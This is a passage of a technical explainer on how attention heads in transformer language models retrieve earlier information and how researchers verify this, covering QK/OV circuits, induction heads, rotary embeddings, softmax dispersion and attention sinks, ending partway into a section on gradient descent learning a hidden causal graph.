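# How attention heads in trained transformers retrieve information, and how to verify it

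## What does an attention head compute, and when does it retrieve?

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the neural-network architecture behind almost all large language models. It moves information from one place in a text to another. Suppose a model reads a long contract and someone then asks it for the notice period. The number is in a clause thousands of words before the point where the model must answer, and in a standard transformer only attention heads can carry information across that distance. A head does this by computing a set of weights over the earlier positions, which anyone with access to the model can inspect. The weights are often largest where a human reader would look. It is harder to tell whether the head then retrieved the answer, and stating that question precisely requires some technical definitions.

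### From text to logits

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer et al., 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, with an encoder for the source sentence and a decoder for the translation. Many later language models keep only the decoder. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti et al., 2024) describes that design step by step.

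A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. The model looks up a vector for each token in a table called the embedding matrix. This vector is the initial value of the residual stream at that token's position. Every layer reads from the residual stream and adds to it. Each layer has an attention block, which contains several heads working in parallel, and a feed-forward block, which transforms the vector at each position separately. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that interpretability researchers still use heavily, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, for a total of 144 heads.

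*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream does no computing itself, but it lets a head in layer 9 use information that a head in layer 2 wrote. The vector at a position therefore soon holds information about more than the token at that position. By the middle of the network, the stream at the word "it" may contain information about the noun that "it" stands for, because an earlier head copied it there. A later head that attends to "it" may therefore be reading information about the noun.

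A decoder predicts each token from the text before it. A causal mask enforces this by setting the attention score of every later position to minus infinity, so a head at position *i* can read only from positions 1 to *i*. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the stream at the final position into logits, one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

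Since every component only adds to the stream, the final vector is a sum, and each logit splits into one contribution per head, one per feed-forward block and one from the original embedding. Ferrando and colleagues use this decomposition to measure how much a single head raises or lowers a given token's logit. But Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) note in *Interpretability in the Wild* that a head's raw contribution does not have quite the right scale, because GPT-2 small normalises the stream just before the unembedding.

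### Scores, weights and values

At each position a head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices and gets three vectors. The query stands for what the position looks for, the key for what it offers for matching, and the value for what it passes on. With $x_i$ for the stream at position $i$:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

To score position $j$ for a reader at position $i$, the head takes the dot product of query and key, which is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way. It divides by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in the query, and applies softmax over the positions that the mask allows. The resulting weights then average the values:

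$$a_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_{j \le i}\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad r_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

A final matrix, $W_O$, maps $r_i$ back to the size of the residual stream, and the head adds the result to the stream. The weights $a_{ij}$ form a table called the attention pattern, with one row for each reading position and one column for each source position. Every row sums to 1, so a head cannot give zero weight to every position, and lowering the weight on one position raises the weight on others. *Factorized Context Attention* (2026) still starts from this attention formula, with the same causal rule.

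Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the typical size of the scores from growing with $d$. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d$. Vaswani and colleagues used queries and keys with 64 entries, so the typical size of a score would be 8 without the division. They suspected that scores that large push the softmax into a region where its gradients almost vanish, which would slow training.

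For example, suppose a head with $d = 64$ is processing the fourth token of a text, and its raw dot products with positions 1 to 4 are 40, 8, 8 and 0. Dividing these by $\sqrt{d} = 8$ gives scaled scores of 5, 1, 1 and 0.

| Position | Scaled score | Exponential | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 148.41 | 0.958 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.018 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.006 |

The weights depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 100 to all four scores would not change them. Position 1's score is 4 higher than position 2's, so its weight is $e^4$, or about 55, times as large. Without the division, the difference would have been 32, and every weight except position 1's would have been about $10^{-14}$ or less.

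Researchers often want one number for how concentrated a row is, and they use its entropy:

$$H_i = -\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} \ln a_{ij}$$

Entropy computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. A row with all its weight on one position has entropy 0, and a uniform row over four positions has $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ nats. The row in the table has about 0.22 nats, so its weight is fairly concentrated. The maximum entropy rises with the number of positions (it is about 6.9 nats for a thousand), so an entropy value is hard to interpret without knowing how many positions the row covers. Entropy also doesn't show which positions get the weight. If the scores of positions 1 and 4 were swapped, the head would attend almost entirely to the wrong token, but the entropy would be the same.

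### Where a head reads and what it writes

Elhage and colleagues rewrote these formulas in a way that most later work on heads has taken over. Substituting the definitions of query, key and value gives

$$q_i \cdot k_j = x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j, \qquad h_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

where $W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top} W_K$, $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, and $h_i$ is what the head adds to the stream at position $i$. The head now has two parts with no parameters in common. The QK circuit fixes the pattern, that is, where the head reads. The OV circuit fixes what the head writes from a position, given that it reads there.

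Elhage and colleagues justify studying the two separately by imagining a model run twice. They record every attention pattern in the first run and hold the patterns fixed at those values in the second. In the simplified transformers they analysed, which have no feed-forward blocks, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens. Full-size models have feed-forward blocks that add non-linear steps, but each head's output is still linear in the stream once its pattern is fixed.

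The split between the QK and OV circuits can cause errors. In one-layer models, Elhage and colleagues found heads that complete phrases by attending to an earlier word. If "keep" appeared earlier, one such head makes "mind" more likely after "in" and "bay" more likely after "at". But the OV circuit receives only "keep", not the current token, so it has to raise "mind" and "bay" together, and the head also favours "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". They often saw errors of this type in the weights.

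An attention pattern therefore doesn't determine what a head writes. For example, three heads could share the row in the table above, and have identical attention plots, but affect the output differently. In this example, the correct next token is "Kyoto" and position 1 holds the evidence for it. At full attention to position 1, the first head's OV circuit would add 2 to the "Kyoto" logit, and the other positions add nothing. With a weight of 0.958, the head adds about 1.92. The second head writes a vector orthogonal to the "Kyoto" direction and adds nothing to the logit. The third writes the opposite of the first head's vector and subtracts about 1.92.

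Wang and colleagues found something close to this in GPT-2 small. Their test sentences introduce two people, say Mary and John, then name John again as the one who gives something away, and stop just before the recipient. The model should continue with "Mary". Three heads in the late layers, which they named Name Mover Heads, give the correct name an average attention weight of 0.59 and raise its logit. Two others, the Negative Name Mover Heads, attend in the same way but lower the logit. To check what the heads write, Wang and colleagues passed the vector at a name's position through a head's OV circuit and on to the unembedding, as if the head had attended only to that name. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time for the Name Mover Heads, against less than 20% for an average head. When they repeated the test with the sign of the OV matrix flipped, the rate was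 98% for the negative heads, against 12% for an average head. It is not settled why a model would contain heads that work against the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model's predictions less confident, which reduces the penalty for mistakes.

### When a head retrieves

Retrieval, then, needs both circuits. A head retrieves on a given input when its pattern puts substantial weight on a target position, meaning an earlier position that holds information the correct answer depends on, and when it writes something from that position that the rest of the model can use. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, state the same double condition and turn it into a quantity. For a correct answer token $y$ with unembedding vector $u_y$, position $j$ contributes through one head

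$$\phi_{ij} = a_{ij}\; u_y^{\top} W_{OV}\, x_j$$

to the logit of $y$. Their illustration is a text that links a person called Yuki to the Eiffel Tower, and a question whose answer is "Yuki". One head gives "Eiffel Tower" a weight of 0.30, but its write is at right angles to the answer, so $\phi$ is about 0. Another gives it only 0.08 and contributes 1.3. Anyone ranking heads by attention would pick the wrong one.

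The problem is mostly hidden when the answer appears word for word in the text, because a head that attends to the answer and copies it does well on either measure. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) introduced the term "retrieval head" in this setting, for heads that fetch a short planted sentence from a long irrelevant text. The scores researchers use to detect such heads are narrower than the definition above.

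A head can also write something the rest of the model can use without directly raising the correct logit, because some heads write signals that only later heads use. In the GPT-2 circuit, for example, previous-token heads write information about a name to the position after it. Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to what followed it, then use that information. Heads that contribute only through later heads can have $\phi$ near zero for the final answer and still be necessary. A direct contribution to the logit is therefore good evidence that a head writes something usable, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that it doesn't, especially in early layers.

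### Three claims about a head

Someone who reports that a head "retrieves the answer" may have any of three claims in mind.

- The pattern matches the dependency: the head puts its weight on the target positions, which the researcher knows from how the data came about and not from the model.
- The model relies on the head: its output changes for the worse when the head stops doing what it does.
- The head belongs to a particular algorithm: it carries out an identifiable step in the procedure by which the model reaches its answer.

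Printing the attention pattern is enough to check the match, but checking whether the model relies on the head requires an intervention. Ablation removes a component's contribution, or replaces it with a neutral one, to see what the model loses. Patching copies an internal quantity from one run or checkpoint into another to see what changes. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) recounts that researchers at first read attention maps more or less as explanations, and turned to interventions after experiments showed that a token can receive heavy attention without mattering much to the prediction.

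A head's attention can closely match a syntactic relation even when the model relies on that head only weakly. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (Timkey and Linzen, 2026) reports this for four heads in GPT-2 small that reliably attend from a verb to its subject. In sentences like "The woman by the window is", Timkey and Linzen forced all four heads to attend from the verb only to the distracting noun, "window". If the model depended on these heads to find the subject, it should then have favoured continuations that suit a window ("dusty") over those that suit a woman ("amused"). They measured this preference on a scale where 1 matches the model's behaviour on "The woman is" and 0 matches its behaviour on "The window is". The score fell from 0.94 to 0.72, so the model still clearly favoured continuations that suit the true subject. The effect was not reliably larger than that of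 redirecting four random heads on this measure, but it was on another measure that covers the whole next-word distribution. These results come from 48 sentences of one construction in one small model, so they are weak evidence of how common such cases are, but one clear case is enough to show that a close match does not guarantee reliance. Timkey and Linzen suggest that the model may also carry the subject's identity along other routes, or that the heads mattered more earlier in training.

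A model can also rely heavily on particular heads for retrieval. Gema and colleagues ablated the 50 heads with the highest contribution scores in Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, and the overlap between its answers and the correct ones on a retrieval test dropped from 0.401 to zero. Without those heads, the model could still do arithmetic and recall memorised facts. Removing random heads instead had little effect. These results support the claim that the model relies on the 50 heads as a group, but they don't show that each one is necessary.

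An ablation that changes behaviour shows that the ablation has an effect on the prompts tested. It does not show what procedure the ablated heads carry out, because several accounts of the mechanism may be compatible with the same result. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts interpretability evidence by the ladder of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose rungs are observing a correlation, intervening, and asking what would have happened in a particular case. Evidence from a lower rung is not enough to support a claim on a higher one. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey of a neighbouring method, also notes that an intervention can succeed without validating the proposed account of what the untouched model computes.

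Rival explanations are hard to count in a large model. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted them in networks trained on simple Boolean functions and small enough to enumerate every candidate. They found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour and several algorithms that passed the same causal tests. These networks were not transformers, and richer tasks may rule out more candidates, but the result gives no reason to assume that an explanation that passes such tests is the only one.

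Suppose a model answers "Where does Yuki live?" from a text that mentions only one city. It might match the name in the question to the name in the text and read off the city beside it, or it might just take the only city there is. In both cases, a head would put nearly all its attention weight on the city, and ablating that head could stop the model from answering correctly. To tell the two procedures apart, one has to give the model a text with two people and two cities.

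## How does a head single out one position among thousands?

When a text mentions two people and two cities, a head that retrieves the right city must give that city's position a higher score than every other position, including the other city's. Scores depend only on the query and the keys, so the key at the right city must contain something the other keys lack. Even the highest score may not be enough, because softmax gives some weight to every position the mask allows, and thousands of positions with mediocre scores can together receive most of the weight.

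### Matching by position and by content

A previous-token head attends to the position just before the current one, whatever token is there. It can do this only if the queries and keys carry information about position. In the text "no no no no", a key that depended on the token alone would be the same everywhere, and the head would have to spread its weight evenly. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) uses repeated tokens to prove that a head without any position encoding cannot learn this pattern. In GPT-2, the stream at each position starts as the sum of the token's embedding and a learned vector for the position. $W_{QK}$ can then pair the vector for position 57 with the vector for position 56, and so on.

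Other heads match by content. Since the score is $x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j$, $W_{QK}$ can pair any feature of the reading position with any feature of the source position, even a different one. In the simplest case, it pairs each token with itself, so the head attends to earlier copies of the current token. Trained heads also match on less literal features, such as meaning or rhyme.

The useful position is often the one right after an earlier copy of the current token. Suppose "Yuki Tanaka" appeared a few pages ago and the current token is "Yuki" again. The useful position is then that of "Tanaka", but the embedding of "Tanaka" contains nothing about "Yuki", so a first-layer head can't find that position by its content.

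### The induction circuit

Two heads in different layers can find the position together. Elhage and colleagues worked out the mechanism in small attention-only models, and Olsson, Elhage and colleagues looked for it in larger models (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022). When the text has the form "A B … A", the model should continue with B. Here A is "Yuki" and B is "Tanaka".

1. At the position of B, a previous-token head in an earlier layer attends one step back and reads A. Its OV circuit writes a vector there that encodes "the token before this one was A". The stream at that position now holds two facts: the token is B, and its predecessor was A.
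2. At the second A, an induction head in a later layer computes a query from the current token, A.
3. The induction head's key matrix picks up the information about predecessors, so the key at B encodes A. Query and key match, and B's position gets a high score. The first A does not, because its key encodes whatever came before it.
4. The induction head's OV circuit picks up the other fact, that the token is B, and raises the logit of B.

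The matching step is easy to write down if one ignores normalisation and everything else in the stream. Let $e_A$ and $e_B$ be the embeddings of the two tokens. After the previous-token head has written to it, the stream at B is roughly $e_B + W_{OV}^{\text{prev}} e_A$, and the induction head's score for that position contains the term

$$e_A^{\top}\; W_{QK}^{\text{ind}}\; W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\; e_A$$

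The circuit works if the product of the two middle matrices gives a large number when the tokens on either side match and a small one when they differ. One of these matrices belongs to the previous-token head, so the induction head's weights alone don't explain its attention pattern. If the previous-token head's output were removed, the induction head would no longer attend to its target, even though its own weights hadn't changed.

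The circuit does not depend on which tokens A and B are, so it can continue a random string of tokens the second time the string appears, even if the string never occurred in training.

Induction covers only part of retrieval. Bayram (2026), in *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, points out that an induction head relies on repeated tokens, while a retrieval head fetches the information needed to answer a question, and the two sets of heads need not coincide. Retrieval in the two-city text still requires a similar earlier step. The embedding of "Kyoto" contains nothing about who lives there, so for a head to pick "Kyoto" over "Osaka" based on the name in the question, an earlier layer must have written the resident's name into the stream at the city's position.

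### Rotary position embeddings

Most open-weight models now encode position with rotary position embeddings, or RoPE. Instead of adding a position vector to the stream, RoPE rotates the queries and keys inside each head. It splits a query or key with $d$ entries into $d/2$ pairs, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. Pair $m$ turns by

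$$g_m = b^{-2(m-1)/d}$$

radians per token, where $b$ is a constant called the base. With the original base of 10,000, the fastest pair turns by 1 radian (about 57 degrees) per token, and the slowest by roughly 1/10,000 of a radian.

The dot product of two arrows depends on the angle between them. If the query and the key each turn in proportion to their own position, the angle changes only with the distance between the two positions. Before division by $\sqrt{d}$, the score is therefore

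$$\sum_{m=1}^{d/2} \lVert q_i^{(m)} \rVert\, \lVert k_j^{(m)} \rVert \cos\!\big(\psi_m + (j-i)\,g_m\big)$$

where $q_i^{(m)}$ and $k_j^{(m)}$ are the arrows before rotation and $\psi_m$ is the angle from the query's arrow to the key's.

When a query and a key line up before rotation, so that $\psi_m = 0$, the fastest pair contributes its full amount at distance 0, 54% of it at distance 1, and −42% at distance 2. Because small shifts change its contribution so much, it is useless for recognising a name that could appear anywhere. The slowest pair still contributes 99.5% of its full amount at a distance of 1,000 tokens, so its contribution depends almost entirely on whether the contents match.

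The fast pairs help a head attend to a token at a fixed distance. If a head offsets its queries by exactly one step of rotation ($\psi_m = g_m$), every pair aligns at position $i-1$, and the fast pairs quickly fall out of alignment everywhere else. Barbero and colleagues prove that this lets a head make a previous-token pattern as sharp as desired, up to any fixed length. They found a very similar arrangement in Gemma 7B, an open-weight model from Google. Among the 16 heads in its first layer, the two that stand out for their use of the fast pairs are a previous-token head and a head that attends to the current token.

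Elsewhere, Gemma 7B mostly favours the slow pairs. Barbero and colleagues averaged the lengths of the query and key arrows over ten Shakespeare quotations and found that the longest by far were among the slowest pairs in every layer. These lengths only limit how much a pair can contribute to a score, so this is indirect evidence that the slow pairs do the matching. Bayram provides causal evidence from several other models: zeroing the slow dimensions in retrieval heads sharply reduced recall.

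RoPE lets a head learn which distances to favour. Barbero and colleagues show that for any query and any chosen distance, some key gets its highest score at exactly that distance. RoPE's usefulness is commonly explained by the claim that it makes attention fade with distance, which would work against long-range retrieval if it were true in general. They show that the fading appears when queries and keys are constant vectors that already line up. With random Gaussian queries and keys, the expected score is zero at every distance.

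In a long enough text, though, even the slow pairs turn enough to matter. Over 128,000 tokens at a base of 10,000, the slowest pair makes about two full turns, so a perfect match can get a low score because of its position. Llama 3, a family of open-weight models from Meta with a context of that length, uses a base of 500,000, so its slowest pair turns only about a quarter of a radian over the same distance. Raising the base doesn't seem to eliminate retrieval heads. Bayram counted 47 in Llama 3.1 8B and 42 in Llama 2 7B, which has the lower base, though the two models also differ in other ways.

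Barbero and colleagues tried a more direct remedy, leaving the slowest quarter of the pairs unrotated. In 2-billion-parameter models trained from scratch, this lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 4.463 to 4.441 on one dataset and barely changed it on the other (6.443 to 6.442). The models had a context of only 8,000 tokens, so the experiment shows that matching can work without the slow rotations at moderate lengths, but it doesn't test whether removing them helps at much longer ones.

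### How a score margin becomes attention weight

Suppose a head has given the target the highest score. How much of its attention the target gets depends on the score margin and on the number of competitors. In the simplest case, $n$ distractors all have the same scaled score $s$, and the target's score is $s + \Delta$. Softmax gives the target the weight

$$w = \frac{e^{s+\Delta}}{e^{s+\Delta} + n\,e^{s}} = \frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta} + n}$$

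The common score $s$ cancels out. Solving for the margin gives $\Delta = \ln n$ for a weight of one half and $\Delta = \ln(99n)$ for a weight of 0.99.

| Distractors | Weight at Δ = 10 | Δ for weight 0.5 | Δ for weight 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 6.9 | 11.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.69 | 9.2 | 13.8 |
| 100,000 | 0.18 | 11.5 | 16.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 13.8 | 18.4 |

If the target's score exceeds every distractor's by a margin of 10, its exponential is about 22,000 times as large as each of theirs. Among 1,000 distractors, the target receives about 96% of the attention weight. Among 100,000, it still has by far the largest weight of any single position, but the distractors together hold 82% of the total. Each tenfold increase in the number of distractors requires another $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ of margin to keep the target's weight the same.

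Real distractors vary in score, and this variation increases their total weight because exponentiation favours the high scores. If the scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the sum of their exponentials is on average $e^{\sigma^2/2}$ times what it would be if every score were at the mean. With $\sigma = 2$, 1,000 distractors then weigh as much as about 7,400 that all score at the mean. Even in a short text, a single close rival can take much of the weight. If "Osaka" scores as high as "Kyoto", neither can get more than half.

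### Why attention disperses in long texts

*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) proves that a head in a standard transformer cannot keep up with longer texts indefinitely by producing ever larger margins. A model has a finite vocabulary, so its input vectors come from a finite set. The feed-forward blocks are continuous functions, which map a bounded region to another bounded region, and attention takes weighted averages, which stay inside the region their inputs span. Queries and keys therefore stay within fixed limits however long the text becomes, and so do the scores.

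Let $\delta$ be the spread, the gap between the highest and lowest possible score. The most favourable case for any position is to have the highest score while all the others have the lowest. Its weight among $n$ positions then satisfies

$$a \le \frac{e^{\delta}}{n}$$

which goes to zero as $n$ grows. Veličković and colleagues call this dispersion. Their theorem covers every softmax head that reads from the whole text, including heads that look perfectly sharp on the lengths the model saw in training.

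A large $\delta$ can delay dispersion considerably, because $e^{\delta}$ grows so quickly. Veličković and colleagues measured the spread across heads in two models on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. It ranged from 2.28 to 14.78 in Gemma 2B, with an average of 5.69, and from 0.09 to 32.74 in Gemma 7B, with an average of 5.82. By the margin formula, a head with a spread of 5.69 can give at most about 7% of its weight to one position out of 4,000. A head with a spread of 32.74 could, in the best case, give one position more than half its weight until the text had more than 10¹⁴ tokens. The theorem therefore puts no practical limit on retrieval for heads near the top of the range, but it matters for heads with ordinary spreads and for heads whose margin over real distractors is much smaller than their spread.

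A small model with a single attention head was trained to find the largest item in a set of up to 16. It was right 98.6% of the time on sets of 16, but its accuracy fell to 81.3% on 256 items, 53.8% on 1,024 and 12.4% on 16,384. As the sets grew, the head's attention weights spread more evenly across the items.

Multiplying all the scores by a constant above 1 at test time sharpens the weights and is equivalent to lowering the softmax temperature. A large enough constant puts nearly all the weight on the highest score. But on large sets the highest score sometimes belongs to the wrong item, and sharpening then makes the error worse. Veličković and colleagues instead chose the temperature from the entropy of each row. This raised accuracy reliably but only slightly, from 53.8% to 57.7% on 1,024 items and from 12.4% to 14.0% on 16,384 items. They present the method as a stopgap, since their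 theorem still applies to it.

*Sharpening with the length.* The margin formula suggests another remedy: if the required margin grows with $\ln n$, multiply the scores by something that grows with $\ln n$ too. Veličković and colleagues mention earlier work from 2022 that did so. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, developed the idea for language models and gave each head a learned factor $s$ (no longer the distractors' score). The margin becomes $s \Delta \ln n$, and the target's weight becomes

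$$w = \frac{n^{s\Delta}}{n^{s\Delta} + n} = \frac{1}{1 + n^{\,1 - s\Delta}}$$

As the text gets longer, the weight now rises towards 1 if $\Delta$ is larger than $1/s$, but still falls towards 0 if $\Delta$ is smaller. With $s = 0.43$, a margin of 5 gives a weight above 0.999 among 1,000 distractors, compared with 0.13 for ordinary softmax. The theorem on dispersion doesn't apply because its proof assumes a fixed temperature, and here the temperature falls with length.

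Nakanishi based the logarithm on a preliminary experiment in which a model with 162 million parameters learned a separate multiplier for every text length from 1 to 1,024 tokens. The learned values closely followed a logarithmic curve. Nakanishi then trained models of the same size with and without Scalable-Softmax on texts of 1,024 tokens and gave them a needle-in-a-haystack test. A sentence hidden in a long text assigned a seven-digit number to a city, and the model had to recall the number. The ordinary model failed beyond short contexts, while the model with Scalable-Softmax remained fairly accurate at about ten times its training length. At 8,000 tokens, even the ordinary model's best head gave the number almost no weight, while heads in the other model concentrated on it.

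The comparison probably overstates how much the scaling helps by countering dispersion. Before the test, Nakanishi raised the RoPE base from 10,000 to 500,000 without retraining, which hurt the ordinary model even on short texts. The scaled model's advantage may therefore come partly from tolerating the changed base better. *Bayesian Attention Mechanism* (2025), a paper on a rival position encoding, independently reports that Scalable-Softmax improved retrieval at long lengths with almost every encoding tested, including RoPE. Models that switched to it after pretraining gained less than models that had it from the start.

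Researchers have proposed other ways to rescale the scores. *TabICLv2* (2026), which describes a model for tabular data, lists one method that makes the strength of the scaling depend on the input and another that sets a temperature for each query regardless of length. It also cites a 2025 analysis that found logarithmic scaling necessary to keep attention sharp. All of these methods magnify margins that the queries and keys have already produced, including a distractor's margin when it has the highest score.

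*A head can rank the right position highly but give it little weight.* In *DYSCO*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a list of a graph's edges and asked for a path from one node to another. Each node on the path has only one outgoing edge, so the model just has to look up the right edge at each step. As the lists grew to 32,000 tokens, accuracy per step fell from over 90% to about 20%. At most steps the model's retrieval heads still ranked the correct edge among the top 5% by attention, but the weight they gave it dropped steeply, much as accuracy did.

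Dispersion would produce such a result, but the result doesn't prove that dispersion is the cause. The top 5% is a loose criterion: fifty out of a thousand edges would meet it, and some errors may come from a wrong edge that ranked higher. Ye and colleagues provide stronger evidence by testing a remedy. At each step, they take the tokens that the retrieval heads weight most and add $\ln \beta$ to those tokens' scores in every head of the model, which replaces $e^{\Delta}$ in the margin formula with $\beta e^{\Delta}$. Without retraining, this improved results on two long-context benchmarks by up to 25% in relative terms at 128,000 tokens. The heads' ranking must therefore have held usable information that the model failed to exploit because its own weights were too diluted.

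### What a head does when nothing matches

Most heads have nothing to retrieve at most positions. For example, an induction head has no target if the current token hasn't appeared earlier in the text. Its attention weights must still sum to 1, and if all the scores were about equal, it would write the average of every value vector in the text into the stream. Trained models avoid this with attention sinks, which are positions that receive the weight when a head has no target. The sink is usually the first token, which is often a special marker for the beginning of the text.

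A sink needs a key that scores well with almost any query, and a value close to zero. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) found both in Llama 3 8B. The first token's value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens. Its keys are also short, but they score highly because they point in nearly the same direction as the queries. In 99% of the model's heads, the first token received more than 0.3 of the attention weight on average. The figure was still 91% when the input was a random sequence of tokens, so the sink depends little on the content of the text.

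A sink also sets a threshold for retrieval. With 1,000 background positions at score 0 and a sink at score 10, the sink gets 96% of the weight when nothing matches, and the head writes almost nothing. A match with score 14 gets 98%, and the head writes its value. But a match with score 8 gets only 11%, compared with 75% without the sink. The target's margin over the sink therefore matters as much as its margin over the distractors.

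*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the beginning-of-text marker. The apostrophe has the longest value vector and the marker the shortest, so the head changes the residual stream substantially when it attends to the apostrophe and hardly at all when it attends to the marker. Barbero and colleagues compare the head to an if–else statement.

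Gu and colleagues trace sinks, at least in part, to the rule that the weights must sum to 1. They trained models of about 60 million parameters and varied one thing at a time. In one variant, each head had an extra learned key whose value was fixed at zero. The sink moved from the first token to this key, and the model predicted text just as well. When they fixed the extra key's value at a large number, the sink moved back to the first token. In another variant, they replaced softmax with a sigmoid, which computes each weight separately, so the weights don't have to sum to 1. The share of heads with a sink fell from 18% to under 1%. When they made the sigmoid weights sum to 1, the share rose to 30%. At 1 billion parameters, the sigmoid model without the rule still had almost no sinks, but its prediction error was slightly higher than the softmax model's (a loss of 3.10 against 3.07).

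Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues argue that sinks help a model keep the vectors at different positions distinct. Attention averages information across positions, and if dozens of layers keep averaging, the vectors grow alike and lose detail. The researchers derive a bound on how strongly one token can affect another's final vector. The bound multiplies the attention weights along each path between the two tokens through the layers, then adds up the products. Weight that goes to a sink is missing from these paths, so sinks slow the mixing. The bound suggests that larger models, and models trained on longer texts, should have stronger sinks. The researchers report evidence for both, and find strong sinks in about 80% of the heads of Llama 3.1 405B.

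To see the mixing directly, Barbero and colleagues changed a single word in a prompt for Gemma 7B ("greatest" to "best") and tracked how far the change spread. It spread much further when they removed the beginning-of-text marker. Some of this increase may arise because training didn't prepare the model for prompts without the marker, rather than because of mixing. Gu and colleagues explain what makes sinks appear, and Barbero and colleagues give a reason for a model to keep them, so the two accounts are compatible. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) makes the stronger claim that softmax models need sinks for tasks that depend on a trigger, such as the apostrophe head's task.

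If sinks are a way to switch a head off, a model with a proper switch should not need them. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, built one. Their gate multiplies the head's weighted average of values, $r_i$, by numbers between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the stream at the reading position:

$$r_i' = r_i \odot \operatorname{sigmoid}(W_g\, x_i)$$

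Here $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $W_g$ is a learned matrix. When the gate is near zero, the head writes almost nothing, wherever it attends. Qiu and colleagues, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen team, trained models with up to 15 billion parameters on up to 3.5 trillion tokens. The gate cut the average share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. The gated models also predicted text better, and they scored over 10 points higher on RULER, a long-context benchmark, when tested on longer texts than they had seen in training. So a large model can do without sinks, without performing worse, if it has another way to keep a head's output near zero.

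Softmax still produces the weights in a gated head, so the margin formula still holds. What changes is how to read the pattern. In an ordinary head, heavy attention to the first token is a fairly good sign that the head is idle. A gated head can be idle while it attends sharply to a word in the middle of the text, and the attention plot would look like retrieval. The contribution $\phi_{ij}$ from position $j$ to the correct logit must then include the gate as well:

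$$\phi_{ij} = a_{ij}\; u_y^{\top} W_O \big(\operatorname{sigmoid}(W_g\, x_i) \odot W_V\, x_j\big)$$

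## How does gradient descent discover which positions matter?

The loss is the only training signal for where a head should attend, because a language model's training data doesn't mark those positions. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token, and gradient descent moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. A head can learn to attend to a target position only if a little more attention there lowers the loss more than a little more attention elsewhere.

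The chain rule makes this exact. Let $z_{ij}$ be the scaled score of position $j$ for a reader at position $i$. Let the credit $c_{ij}$ be the rate at which the loss would fall if the head added a little more of the value $v_j$ to its output. Because the weights sum to 1, raising $z_{ij}$ moves the output towards $v_j$ and away from everything else, which gives

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_{ij}} = a_{ij}\Big(c_{ij} - \sum_{k \le i} a_{ik}\, c_{ik}\Big)$$

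Gradient descent therefore raises a position's score if its credit is above the head's current average and lowers it if its credit is below. The size of the change is proportional to the attention weight the position already has. When attention is spread evenly over 1,000 positions, that weight is only 0.001.

Credit also depends on what the head writes. If the OV circuit writes nothing useful from the right position, that position gets no more credit than the others, and the QK circuit gets no signal to attend to it. A proof that training finds the right positions has to show where the first difference in credit comes from. Two papers do this for tasks whose dependencies are known in advance.

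### A task with a hidden graph

*How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024) generates sequences from a hidden graph over positions. An arrow from position 3 to position 7 makes position 3 the parent of position 7. Each position has at most one parent, which is always an earlier position, and the graph is the same for every sequence.

For each sequence, the generator draws a new table of transition probabilities $\pi(w \mid u)$, the probability that a child's token is $w$ when its parent's token is $u$. It then fills in the positions in order, drawing each token from the table's row for its parent's token. Tokens without a parent are drawn from the table's long-run distribution $\mu$. The last token is uniformly random, and the model has to predict what would follow it under the same table.

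Since the table is new each time, the model cannot memorise it. It has to estimate the table from the parent–child pairs in the sequence, so it must identify which positions form pairs. If every position's parent is the position just before it, the sequence is an ordinary Markov chain, and an induction head can estimate the table. If each even position's parent is the odd position just before it, the sequence is a list of input–output pairs from an unknown function.

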